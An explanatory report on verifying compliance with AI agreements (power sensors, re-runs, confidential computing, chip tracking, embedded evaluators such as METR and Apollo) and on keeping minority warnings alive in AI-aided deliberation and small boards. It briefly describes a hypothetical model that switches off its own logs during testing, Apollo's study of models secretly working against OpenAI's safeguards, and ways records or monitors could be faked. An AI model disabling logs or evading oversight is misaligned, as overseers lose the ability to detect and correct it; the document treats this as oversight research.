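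The repeated work matches the original only approximately, so the inspector has to allow for differences. Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might be able to fake records of work it never did, so the inspector needs further tests, which researchers are still developing. Re-running works best alongside power sensors, because the sensors can reveal unexplained chip time while the re-runs test the developer's explanation.

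The computer that repeats the work has to read the model, the code and the data. Baker and colleagues propose repeating the work in a "trusted cluster", a small data center that both sides guard. The inspecting side supplies and secures the chips, so it can trust their results. The inspected side controls communications and exits, so it knows that only a small, agreed amount of information gets out, such as "complies" or "does not comply". This may mean blocking radio signals and checking people as they leave.

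### Sealing the calculation inside a chip

Confidential computing is meant to get the same result with hardware inside an ordinary data center. Two parties encrypt their information and release it only to a program that both have read in advance and that runs on a specific chip. An inspector could test a model this way, with the developer providing the model, the inspector providing the questions, and only the result coming out. The developer can't see the questions and prepare for them, and the inspector can't copy the model.

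The chip also signs the result to confirm which program produced it, which is called attestation. Chips that also allow only approved system software to start could sign a record of every job they ran, including the code and data behind each model. This could be the most precise way to check an AI agreement, because the evidence would come from the calculation itself. Britain's AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot of safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, which makes privacy software.

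But the inspector has to trust the chips, which may come from a rival's supply chain and run in a rival's building. Their security record is mixed. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security device with a high security certification. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually can't fix a hardware flaw once the chip is made. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

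They doubt that the current or next generation of chips will be secure enough. Today's chips may be adequate for two companies with a contract and a reputation to lose, but they are unlikely to withstand a state's intelligence service. The warhead test avoids much of this problem because its detectors have no electronics to hack.

A more ambitious idea is to make chips that refuse to do banned work. These would stop violations as well as reveal them, but whoever controlled the approvals might be able to shut down a competitor's data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. An unconditional racer would want that control more than anyone, so a funder should be wary of any version that gives control to one company or government.

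### Looking for hidden data centers

Inspectors visiting a known data center can count its chips and check whether anyone has tampered with cameras or sensors. They can also check the building's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does at nuclear sites. Hosts have long accompanied nuclear inspectors to limit what they see. A data center's location is much less sensitive than its contents, and the United States and the Soviet Union were willing to tell each other where their nuclear bases were.

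Finding undeclared sites is harder. Satellite images, inspections of suspicious buildings and suppliers' records help, but Baker and colleagues treat them as supplements because a determined state could get around them. Another approach is to track chips from the factory until they are destroyed, with random checks on who owns them and where they are. This could work even if a developer spread its training over many small sites, but it would be easier for new chips than for the millions already sold.

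### Asking the people who work there

Employees can report any kind of violation, including a broken promise about safety practice that no sensor would detect. Baker and colleagues suggest letting them read some of their employer's declarations in confidence, so they can recognize a false one, and holding regular in-person meetings between them and inspectors. Rewards and anonymous reporting could encourage employees to speak up. Inspectors could also interview staff and look for contradictions. Both sides would agree on a narrow list of questions beforehand to protect technical secrets.

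Large projects are hard to keep quiet. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta listed 529 to Llama 3, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini. If each of 287 people independently had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, there would be a 94% chance that at least one did. If only 20 people knew about it, the chance would fall to 18%. Relying on insiders to report violations is weakest against a small, closely watched group, and it will become weaker as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

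Intelligence agencies can look for violations without anyone's permission, and the IAEA has often learned about violations from them. Their evidence is hard for a third party to check, and a state may spy for other reasons. The CIA used inspection teams in Iraq to gather intelligence, so any agreement needs to keep its inspectors separate from intelligence work.

### An AI auditor that forgets

Human inspectors can't unlearn a trade secret, but the operator of Forethought's proposed AI auditor would delete its records once it had answered the agreed questions. The auditor could check the broadest range of promises, since it could compare a company's claims about its safety practice with emails, test results and monitoring logs. A fixed list of questions also limits leaks. Twenty yes-or-no answers can distinguish over a million possibilities, so a rival that could keep asking new questions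 might eventually extract the secrets.

Both sides would have to trust the operator, the hardware and the auditor's judgment. Forethought considers this one of the more difficult technologies it sketches, because the most useful versions need very high reliability. They need to be even more reliable when an organization alters its records to mislead the auditor, perhaps with help from its own AI. Forethought suggests starting with easier jobs, such as checking that a company withheld only legally protected documents from a lawsuit, or showing investors that a business is viable without disclosing its detailed accounts.

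Two of its suggested research projects bear directly on arms control. One is a system that tries to tell whether its surroundings are real or fake, and the other is a way to prove exactly what code is running on a computer in a room with both parties. A trusted cluster would be a natural place for an auditor, because the inspecting side would already have secured the chips and the inspected side would already control what left the cluster.

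The auditor also has to run on a model, and the companies that make the best models may be the ones under inspection. A laboratory would have good reason to reject an auditor that ran on a competitor's model. Using two auditors from different developers, and investigating whenever they disagreed, would reduce this problem but would not catch errors that both models made.

### Pledges and working checks in 2026

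The most advanced checks now in use are done by people. In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, pledged the same. The pledges followed a July letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Later in September several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

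Anthropic put its pledge into practice in October by giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment teams, according to a Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what they cover. Other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish.

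METR's first report under this arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), came out on November 5. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the removed information "could accelerate other AI developers".

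That explanation is plausible. Details of how a laboratory speeds up its research can make a race worse, so publishing them might have harmed careful actors too. But the redactions leave readers dependent on METR's judgment, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could show whether independent experts reach the same conclusion. A funder could pay for this fairly cheaply if Anthropic agreed.

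OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on November 16. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, because each assessor gets only the access its task requires. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. A six-person team from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against OpenAI and whether the company's safeguards would detect this.

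Under its terms, Apollo can't publish information from interviews with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it weakens the conclusions. Disclosing a refusal is better than silence, but the rule still gives the inspected company some control over the kind of evidence that best reveals broken safety promises.

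These arrangements check what companies claim about their own risks. They don't check an agreement between rivals, since neither company has promised to hold back if the other does. NDTV reports that some experts question the evaluators' independence because both companies choose their own. Still, METR now works inside two competing laboratories, which makes it the closest thing the industry has to a shared inspector. If the two ever agreed to a joint limit, they could ask METR to confirm it, building on its existing work with both.

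Governments have done less. In late September the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI-related incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the next step would be shared protocols for threats such as AI agents that nobody can control, according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. In November he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports.

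Shared testing methods could eventually help the two governments agree on what an inspection should measure. The incident channel doesn't verify anything, because it relies on each side to report its own accidents. A lack of reports could mean either that nothing went wrong or that one side chose not to report an accident. As of November 17, public statements didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

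### Which method to choose

Baker and colleagues think that methods based on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but that developers could probably get around methods based on chips or sensors until research makes substantial progress. The table's grouping follows their assessment and Forethought's. The two-year estimate is a rough judgment, and it assumes that someone pays for prototypes and for teams to attack them.

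A funder who wants results soon should combine methods from the first group, since their weaknesses differ. For example, staff may know about a project that an audit of chip time would miss. Anyone who expects a treaty between hostile states should start funding the second group now, because negotiators can't wait years for equipment once leaders are ready to sign.

| Method | What it can prove | What stays hidden | What both sides must trust |
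|---|---|---|---|
| **Cheap and deployable now** | | | |
| Declared chip time checked against company records | The accounts add up | Models, code and data | The records |
| Visits to known data centers | The declared chips are there | What the chips calculate | Inspectors not to spy |
| Interviews and whistleblower programs | Some violations of any kind | Anything outside the agreed questions | Employees' willingness to speak |
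| Embedded outside evaluators | Whether safety practice matches a company's claims | Whatever the company redacts | The evaluator's judgment and independence |
| **Promising within about two years** | | | |
| Power sensors plus re-runs in a trusted cluster | Declared work happened, and little else did | Everything except the verdict and power readings | Equipment that both sides have examined |
| Confidential computing for single tests | A model passed or failed | The model and the questions | The chip's security |
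| Tracking new chips from the factory | Few new chips have gone to secret sites | What the chips calculate | Manufacturers' records and random checks |
| AI auditor for cooperative companies | Answers to agreed questions | The underlying records | The operator and the auditor's model |
| **Unproven** | | | |
| Signed records of every job, between hostile states | Exactly what each chip did | Models, code and data | Chips that a rival may have made or housed |
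| Taps on all traffic between chips | Chips ran only the declared work | Models and data, if the taps are secure | Redesigned hardware |
| Chips that refuse banned work | Banned work can't run on them | Models, code and data | Whoever controls the approvals |
| AI auditor against an organization that fakes its records | Whether it is cheating | The underlying records | The auditor's ability to detect deception |

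## Combine many people's views with AI without losing the minority

Several of the cheapest ways to check compliance with an AI agreement depend on employees speaking up, but a warning helps only if it reaches the people who decide. An organization with thousands of staff, or a government consulting the public, can now use AI to condense everyone's views into a page or two, and the summary may leave out the warning.

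Early warnings usually come from a minority, often because those people have seen something the others haven't. Suppose a laboratory asks 200 employees whether a model is ready for release. Of these, 194 say yes, but the other six ran a test in which the model switched off its own logs. An AI could accurately summarize the responses as broad support for release with continued monitoring, yet leave out the test result, which might have changed the decision.

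A good tool keeps a minority objection and its reason visible so that somebody can check it. It doesn't have to make the majority agree, since most minority views aren't warnings and many are wrong. Even without AI, groups are bad at keeping objections visible. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) cites research showing that groups favor information everyone already has over information only one member has. Committees and expert teams can protect dissent by changing how they meet, but when hundreds of people take part, much depends on how the software combines their views.

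### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine writes a statement that a small group can endorse. Its name comes from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe how it works with groups of about five:

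1. Each person privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts many candidate statements from these opinions.
3. Another model predicts, from each person's opinion, how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to select the best candidates.
5. The participants rank those candidates themselves, then privately criticize the winner.
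6. The system uses the criticisms to draft and rank new statements, and the participants vote again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six and offered one member of each group a bonus for writing statements the others preferred. Participants chose the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. This is a modest lead over people who had some training but weren't professional mediators.

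The researchers also tested how much weight the statements gave dissenters. They used a text-analysis model to place every opinion and statement on a line from "disagree" to "agree", then estimated how much each side had influenced the statement's position. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight was 0.29 in the first statement, matching their share, and 0.36 in the statement written after the criticisms.

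Few tools have been tested this carefully, but the test measures which way a statement leans, not what it contains. If two people in five want to delay a release because the logs went missing, a statement that says "release cautiously" leans toward them without mentioning the logs. The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to judge the statements. The outsiders thought the machine captured the majority's view better than the human mediators did, but their judgments showed no significant difference in whether the minority's view was included.

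The voting rule also affects what happens to dissenters. Suppose the same five people would give three drafts these scores out of 10 (invented numbers).

| Draft | Three who favor release | Two who favor delay | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 9 | 1 | 5.8 | 1 |
| Release with extra monitoring | 6 | 4 | 5.2 | 4 |
| Delay and repeat the test | 2 | 9 | 4.8 | 2 |

The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares drafts in pairs. "Release now" wins both of its comparisons by three votes to two and has the highest average score. Extra monitoring would win instead under a rule based only on the unhappiest person's score.

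An earlier version of the system tried both averages and the unhappiest-person rule. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains that rules based on ratings may reward exaggeration. In this example, if one dissenter claimed to rate extra monitoring at 1 instead of 4, the unhappiest-person rule would switch to delay. Rankings leave less room for this. The paper adds that an organizer can change the voting rule to give minorities more weight, and that everyone can see the change. No voting rule can address the missing logs if none of the drafts mentions them.

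### Polis

Participants in Polis, an online consultation system, submit short statements and vote to agree or disagree with each other's. Software groups people who voted alike and reports which statements are typical of each group and which have support across groups, without trying to write a single text. *Habermolt* (2026) describes this as surfacing "the geometry of disagreement".

Polis looks for statements with support across groups by calculating what it calls group-informed consensus. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with a statement by dividing the number who agreed plus 1 by the number who voted plus 2. The added numbers keep a handful of votes from producing an estimate of 0% or 100%. Polis then multiplies the groups' estimates together. The next table uses invented votes from one group of 80 people and another of 20.

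| Statement | Agree in group of 80 | Agree in group of 20 | Overall agreement | Group-informed consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release on schedule | 75 | 4 | 79% | 0.21 |
| Repeat the logging test first | 60 | 14 | 74% | 0.51 |
| Cancel the release | 8 | 16 | 24% | 0.08 |

Releasing on schedule has the most support, but repeating the test scores much higher because both groups support it. The smaller group can keep a statement off the consensus list but can't put its own favorite there. "Cancel the release" would appear only among the statements typical of that group, so a manager who reads just the consensus list would miss it.

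The smaller group has this power only because its members voted alike on many statements. If the six employees who saw the logs disappear agree with their colleagues about everything else, Polis would place them in the large group, where their votes would barely change the score. Tessler and colleagues (2026) also point out that votes on separate statements can miss the reasoning behind them.

### Community Notes

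Users of the social network X can write notes that add context to misleading posts, and can rate each other's notes. X publishes a note only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, an approach called bridging. Meta uses a similar system.

A statistical model predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

rating ≈ μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to call notes helpful, and i_u is how generous rater u is. The numbers f_u and f_n place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints, so their product is large when the two are on the same side. The term i_n is the note's helpfulness after the model adjusts for raters favoring notes from their own side. According to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026), X publishes a note when i_n is at least 0.40.

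Suppose μ is 0.2, every rater is equally generous (i_u = 0), and raters sit at either −1 or +1 on the viewpoint scale. Ninety raters at −1 call a note helpful and ten at +1 call it unhelpful. The average rating is 0.9, but i_n is 0.3 because an f_n of −0.5 accounts for the difference between the two sides. The model then gives 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1 for raters at −1 and 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.5 = 0 for raters at +1. X would not publish the note. If 80% of one side and 70% of the other found a note helpful, i_n would be 0.55 and X would publish it. The real model also penalizes large values, and it penalizes i_n five times as heavily as f_n, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where possible.

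Bridging prevents one side from winning just by having more raters, but it also filters out warnings that few people on any side understand. If only 20% of the raters at each end found a note helpful, its score, i_n, would be 0. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X limits the model to one dimension of opinion, at least until it has more data. A disagreement between specialists and everyone else may be unrelated to that dimension.

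*Community Notes* (2025), a study of X's notes program in several languages, reports that X publishes only about a tenth of the notes people write. It cites a 2024 report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, which found that 74% of accurate notes about election misinformation never got enough agreement to appear. It also cites evidence that published notes tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects. Publishing a small number of mostly accurate notes may suit a label that millions of people will see. An alarm system needs to let more warnings through, even if more of them are false, because checking a false alarm about a dangerous model usually does much less harm than missing a real one.

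The program may also discourage people from expressing correct views before others accept them. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) explains that when a note's score falls below −0.05, its author and the raters who called it helpful may receive negative feedback. A safety engineer under such a rule would learn to predict what colleagues will accept.

Community Notes is more transparent than most alternatives because X publishes its code and data. Outsiders can read the withheld notes and see why they failed. *Request a Note* (2025) ran the program independently and matched 99.7% of X's decisions. A laboratory running a private version could hide both the code and the data.

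### A list that has to include the minority

In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023) produce a short list of statements that may contradict each other, rather than seeking one text that everybody can accept. They also prove guarantees about whom the list represents. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) calls this the only method so far with verifiable guarantees of representation.

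With n people and k statements, each statement stands for n/k people. For example, with 100 people and five statements, each stands for 20. The list passes the test, called balanced justified representation, if the people can be divided evenly among the statements without neglecting any group. A group of at least n/k people is neglected if they would all rate the same missing statement at or above some level, but all rate their assigned statement below that level.

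The method builds the list one statement at a time. It looks for the statement that some group of 20 people would all rate highly, judging by the lowest rating in the group. It adds that statement to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the search with the rest. A language model writes the statements and predicts how each person would rate them.

Suppose 45 of 100 employees want to release a model now, 35 want to release it with extra monitoring and 20 want to delay until someone repeats the logging test. Everyone rates their own position 6, a neighboring one 3 and the opposite one 0. The resulting list has two statements for immediate release, two for extra monitoring and one for delay.

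If people chose a single text by ranked voting, they would choose "release with extra monitoring". It beats immediate release by 55 votes to 45, because the 20 who want a delay rank it second, and it beats delay by 80 to 20. The 20 have influenced the result, but the text could leave out that anyone wanted a delay, and why.

The guarantee rules out only lists that leave everyone in a group of 20 people who agree dissatisfied. One well-matched member is enough to satisfy it, so the group may not get its own statement. Smaller groups qualify only if the list is longer. For the six employees out of 200 to qualify, it would need at least 34 statements, and few executives will read that many, so small groups with unusual knowledge need some other protection.

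The mathematics also assumes that the language model writes statements and predicts ratings perfectly. A follow-up paper, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), works out how the guarantee weakens when the model makes errors. Suppose the predicted ratings can be off by one point, and the model's statements attract only 80% of the supporters that the best possible statements would. A group then needs 25 members instead of 20 to be covered by the guarantee, and it counts as neglected only if its members' ratings fall short by more than two points.

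Fish and colleagues tried the original method on abortion policy, on which Americans hold firm and opposed views. They drew five statements from the answers of 100 US residents, then asked 100 other residents to rate them. They matched 20 people to each statement, and 84 of the 100 said their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally". The figure was 78 when they simply asked GPT-4o for five representative statements. The largest neglected group they could find had five members for their own list and nine for GPT-4o's, both well short of the 20 people matched to each statement.

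The gap is small, perhaps because language models already know the usual positions on abortion. Boehmer and colleagues found bigger differences with drug reviews and with comments on improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. They checked how many sample statements would expose a neglected group, and found 5% to 19% for their method and 13% to 65% for a single request to GPT-4o. GPT-4o also judged these results, though through a separate procedure, so people still need to confirm them.

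Boehmer and colleagues also changed how much space each view gets. If nine people hold one opinion and one holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would suggest an even split, so their version gives the majority nine-tenths of the words. This represents public opinion fairly, but a warning's importance doesn't depend on how many people have noticed it. An organizer looking for dangers might prefer to give each argument equal space and print its number of supporters beside it.

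### Do language models drop minority opinions?

Many organizations will skip these methods and ask a language model for a summary. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on thousands of opinions from Americans. For each of two questions, one about tariffs and one about how AI changes people's lives, the researchers collected 1,000 opinions and asked participants whether their view differed from most Americans'. The researchers then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, on a scale from 0 to 1.

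Every model represented the self-described minority less well, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers used software to pick out unusual opinions instead, most models again did worse on those, with average gaps of 0.03 and 0.04. Randomly chosen opinions showed a gap of only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size doesn't explain the result.

The 0.08 gap is larger than the 0.07 difference between the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models in the same study, so buying a better model is unlikely to solve the problem. The exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain because the scores came from a smaller AI model, trained on human judgments, that agreed with people only moderately well (a correlation of about 0.48).

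The two ways of finding minorities picked out groups with less than 10% overlap. People who felt they were in a minority often hedged, writing things like "I'm not sure". The unusual opinions came from people who didn't realize their reasoning was rare, such as someone who thought tariffs would restart conversations about race. This is a problem for early warnings, which are often both hedged and unusual. For example, an engineer who has seen one strange test result is likely to write that it may be nothing.

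*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) found that AI summaries of European Parliament debates represented speakers of less widely used languages less faithfully, even when the models worked from official translations. Claude models in particular covered speeches by left-of-center parties more completely than those by other parties. An international consultation on AI could lose views from small countries in the same way.

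Summaries can also look more representative than they are. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes an imaginary assembly whose factions have five, four, two and two members. A statement that represents only the two largest factions satisfies nine of the 13 members, or 69%, but leaves out half of the factions. An organizer who wants to protect minorities should check how many factions a summary represents, as well as how many people.

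### When groups converge

The Habermas Machine changed people's opinions as well as describing them. In one set of groups, 22.8% were unanimous before the discussions and 38.6% afterwards. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of discussions and the minority in 20% to 26%, so minorities also won people over, but less often.

Convergence is good if people have learned something and bad if they have stopped mentioning their doubts. These experiments can't show which happened, because questions such as the right voting age have no answer to check against. Tessler and colleagues did test one worrying explanation, that the machine's statements were slanted, and found no evidence that this explained the shifts.

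Using AI before a discussion can also increase convergence during it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), some participants prepared by reflecting on the issue with an AI, some did a static version of the exercise and some did neither. People in all three conditions changed their opinions by about the same amount from start to finish. But during the discussion, the distance between the most extreme members shrank by 0.56 in the AI-guided groups, 0.45 in the static groups and 0.37 in the others. The researchers acknowledge that the AI might have either helped people think or steered them. Organizers can preserve evidence of people's original views by recording them before the AI is involved.

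Replacing the people with AI delegates would make the loss of minority views worse. The September 2026 study of simulated groups found that language models replaying a human discussion reached near-total agreement, which made them poor stand-ins for the people. Yang, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *AI Epistemic Risks*, warn more generally that feedback between people and AI systems is already making views more uniform.

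### Use by governments and AI companies

Polis has the longest public record. Taiwan and Australia have used it in making national policy, according to Boehmer and colleagues, and the United Nations has used a similar system called Remesh in peacebuilding. AI companies have mostly run experiments. Meta and OpenAI have asked the public how AI should behave, and an OpenAI program helped pay for Fish and colleagues' research, which included a pilot asking Americans how far chatbots should adapt to each user.

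Those consultations concerned public policy and product design, so they provide little evidence on whether such a tool would preserve a safety engineer's objection to a release. Forethought's proposed AI facilitator includes a step that would help by looking for the participants most likely to have information that would change the group's conclusions. In the logging example, it would go back to the six employees and ask what they saw. Nobody has shown that current models can identify such people reliably, and someone with a false story could exploit the step.

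### Do these tools manufacture agreement?

Some critics think the aim of consensus is wrong. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarizes their case. Volpe argues that optimizing for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together, and that Habermas didn't think deliberation should be organized to produce consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that the choice of training data, target and voting rule builds in a view of what deliberation is for. *Computation and Deliberation*, a Communications of the ACM blog post on the Habermas Machine, says that AI should support the human relationships in democratic life.

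*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) warns that fair procedures may clash with people's preference for validation and avoiding conflict. A system trained to win approval could learn to write statements too vague for anyone to reject. This concern applies to the Habermas Machine, which learned from participants' ratings. Approval is also weak evidence that a statement is complete, since someone can endorse a text that leaves out their own warning.

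Tessler and colleagues reply that people can't act together without some agreement. They add that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it without sharing every view in it, because the process was fair. Participants also vote on and criticize the statements, so the AI's text is only a proposal.

Decisions do require a single answer. A laboratory has to either release a model or hold it back, even if its staff produced five conflicting statements. Two rival laboratories negotiating a pause need one agreed text, and bridging is a sensible way to look for terms that engineers on both sides would accept. But a record of what people think doesn't have to be a single text. An organizer can list people's views first, let the decision-makers read the list, then draft the common text and attach the main objections in the objectors' own words.

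Requiring both documents would also make these tools less useful to racing developers. A laboratory in a hurry would gladly pay for a statement that its staff support the release, which it could show to regulators. It would be less keen on a list in which one in five statements was a call to wait. A funder could make publishing the list a condition of the grant.

The objector's own words matter because colleagues may discount an AI's version of them. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a Korean experiment on groups with one junior member, in which senior members discounted the AI's version and left the junior members feeling ignored.

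### A test any organizer can run

An organizer can find out what a tool drops by planting arguments in its input and looking for them in the output. The test should use a copy of an old consultation, so that invented opinions don't influence a real decision.

1. Take 100 real opinions and replace some of them with planted ones. Give one argument to 40 people and another to five. Give a third to another five, but word it with doubt ("it may be nothing, but..."). Each should include a specific reason, such as "the model switched off its logs in test 14, and nobody has repeated the test".
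2. Write a fourth argument and leave it out. If it turns up in a summary anyway, the model is supplying stock arguments of its own.
3. Run the tool ten times at a fixed length, shuffling the opinions each time. Longer texts can cover more views simply because they are longer.
4. Ask two people who don't know how many supporters each argument had to score every summary. An argument gets 0 if it is absent, 1 if the summary mentions the topic without the reason, 2 if it gives a weakened reason and 3 if the reason survives at full strength.

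A summary that said "Some staff raised concerns about monitoring" would score 1 for the logging argument. People should do the scoring, because in the study of 18 summarizers, ratings from off-the-shelf language models never correlated above 0.4 with human ratings. Ten runs are enough to catch frequent failures. If a tool drops an argument one time in five, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten summaries will omit it.

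Invented results might look like this:

| Argument | Supporters | Summaries that mention it | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 40 | 10 of 10 | 2.8 |
| Rare, stated firmly | 5 | 8 of 10 | 1.5 |
| Rare, stated with doubt | 5 | 4 of 10 | 0.6 |
| Left out of the input | 0 | 1 of 10 | 0.1 |

This tool would be adequate for finding common themes but unsafe for finding warnings, especially tentative ones. If the organizer planted more arguments, they could also compare each one's share of the text with its share of supporters. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) similarly checks whether a topic appears in AI-written book reviews and whether it appears in the right proportion.

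A tool that fails can still be useful if people read the opinions it is most likely to leave out. In the study of 18 summarizers, software flagged 108 of the 1,000 opinions on tariffs as unusual. At 65 words each, the average length in the Habermas Machine experiments, they would come to about 7,000 words, which one person could read in half an hour. The people who felt they were in a minority were mostly not the ones whose opinions were flagged, so the organizer should also ask all participants whether their view differs from most people's and read the answers of those who say yes.

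## Protect dissent inside a small decision-making group

A safety board of five people doesn't need software to summarize its views, because everyone can speak. But a member with doubts may keep quiet, especially if the others are more senior, or may speak up and be overruled by someone with more authority.

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. They feared that the cold would stop rubber seals in the boosters from working, and wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest launch so far. After NASA managers objected, a Thiokol manager told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four Thiokol managers then approved the launch over the engineers' objections. The shuttle broke up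 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. The presidential commission that investigated found that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the written advice against launching or the engineers' continuing opposition.

Boards, expert panels and crisis teams can guard against this with a procedure of five steps:

1. Each member writes down a judgment before any discussion.
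2. The group collects everyone's reasons on one list, without names.
3. A person or an AI argues against the choice that is emerging.
4. The group decides.
5. Anyone who disagrees files a dissent, with a prediction that somebody can check later.

The evidence is strongest for the first step. The case for the last rests mostly on reasoning.

### Write judgments down before anyone speaks

In this invented example, five board members privately estimate how many weeks a safety fix will take, and the true answer is 13.

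| | Five estimates | Average | Group's error | Typical member's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 4, 8, 10, 14, 24 | 12 | 1 | 5.8 |
| After moving halfway to the chair's 8 | 6, 8, 9, 11, 16 | 10 | 3 | 4.2 |

The group's average got worse even though the typical member's estimate got better. High and low guesses had been canceling out, but the chair's influence pulled them all the same way. The square of the group's error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Here that is 47.4 − 46.4 = 1 before the discussion and 20.6 − 11.6 = 9 after it.

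In 2011, Jan Lorenz and his co-authors found that when people saw each other's estimates, the spread narrowed but the group became no more accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* explains that estimates can bunch more tightly around a biased value, which looks like agreement.

Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola reached a more hopeful result in 2017 by looking at who influences whom. *Cultural selection shapes network structure* summarizes their finding that decentralized groups became more accurate over time, while groups in which a few central people had outsized influence were more likely to drift into error. In a decentralized group, people who know more tend to change their estimates less, so the average moves toward them. If only the member who said 4 weeks had moved halfway to the group's average, that average would have risen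 from 12 to 12.8. In a centralized group, everyone moves toward the central person, whether or not that person knows more.

*The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* argues from data on 2,885 people that the starting estimates matter too. If the five estimates were 4, 5, 6, 7 and 48, and the truth was 6, the group would get closer by following any of the first four members than by taking the average, 14.

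Most boards have a chair, which makes them centralized, so the chair should reveal an estimate at the same time as everyone else. Members should then revise their estimates once, in writing. More rounds may add little. In the six-person groups described in *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, the median individual error on one task fell from 11.9 to 10.0 after people first saw each other's answers, and only to 9.8 after the next round.

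Writing also captures views that people won't voice. According to *A normative theory of luck*, people hold back private beliefs because they think others know better or because they feel uncomfortable going against the crowd. In an experiment on moral judgments, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026), 56% of the answers people gave aloud under the influence of a human group differed from what they wrote privately at the same time. When the influence came from an AI, the figure was below 3%.

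### Put the reasons on one list

Private judgments aren't enough when each member has different evidence. Psychologists study this problem with "hidden profile" tasks, in which the best option looks best only after members pool what each of them knows.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 281 groups of five to choose a city to host a sporting event. Each member's fact sheet favored one city, but all 30 facts together favored another. Some groups had an AI facilitator that prompted quiet members and kept track of pros and cons. Every member contributed a new fact in 61% of the groups with the facilitator, compared with 39% of those without, and the facilitated discussions covered about three more facts on average.

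The decisions didn't improve. Of the groups with the AI, 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. If the AI-assisted groups had just counted the good and bad facts they had mentioned, 63% would have chosen correctly. Their choices correlated much more strongly with facts about the early favorite than with facts about the best city. A board should therefore finish its list and score each option against it before anyone argues for a favorite.

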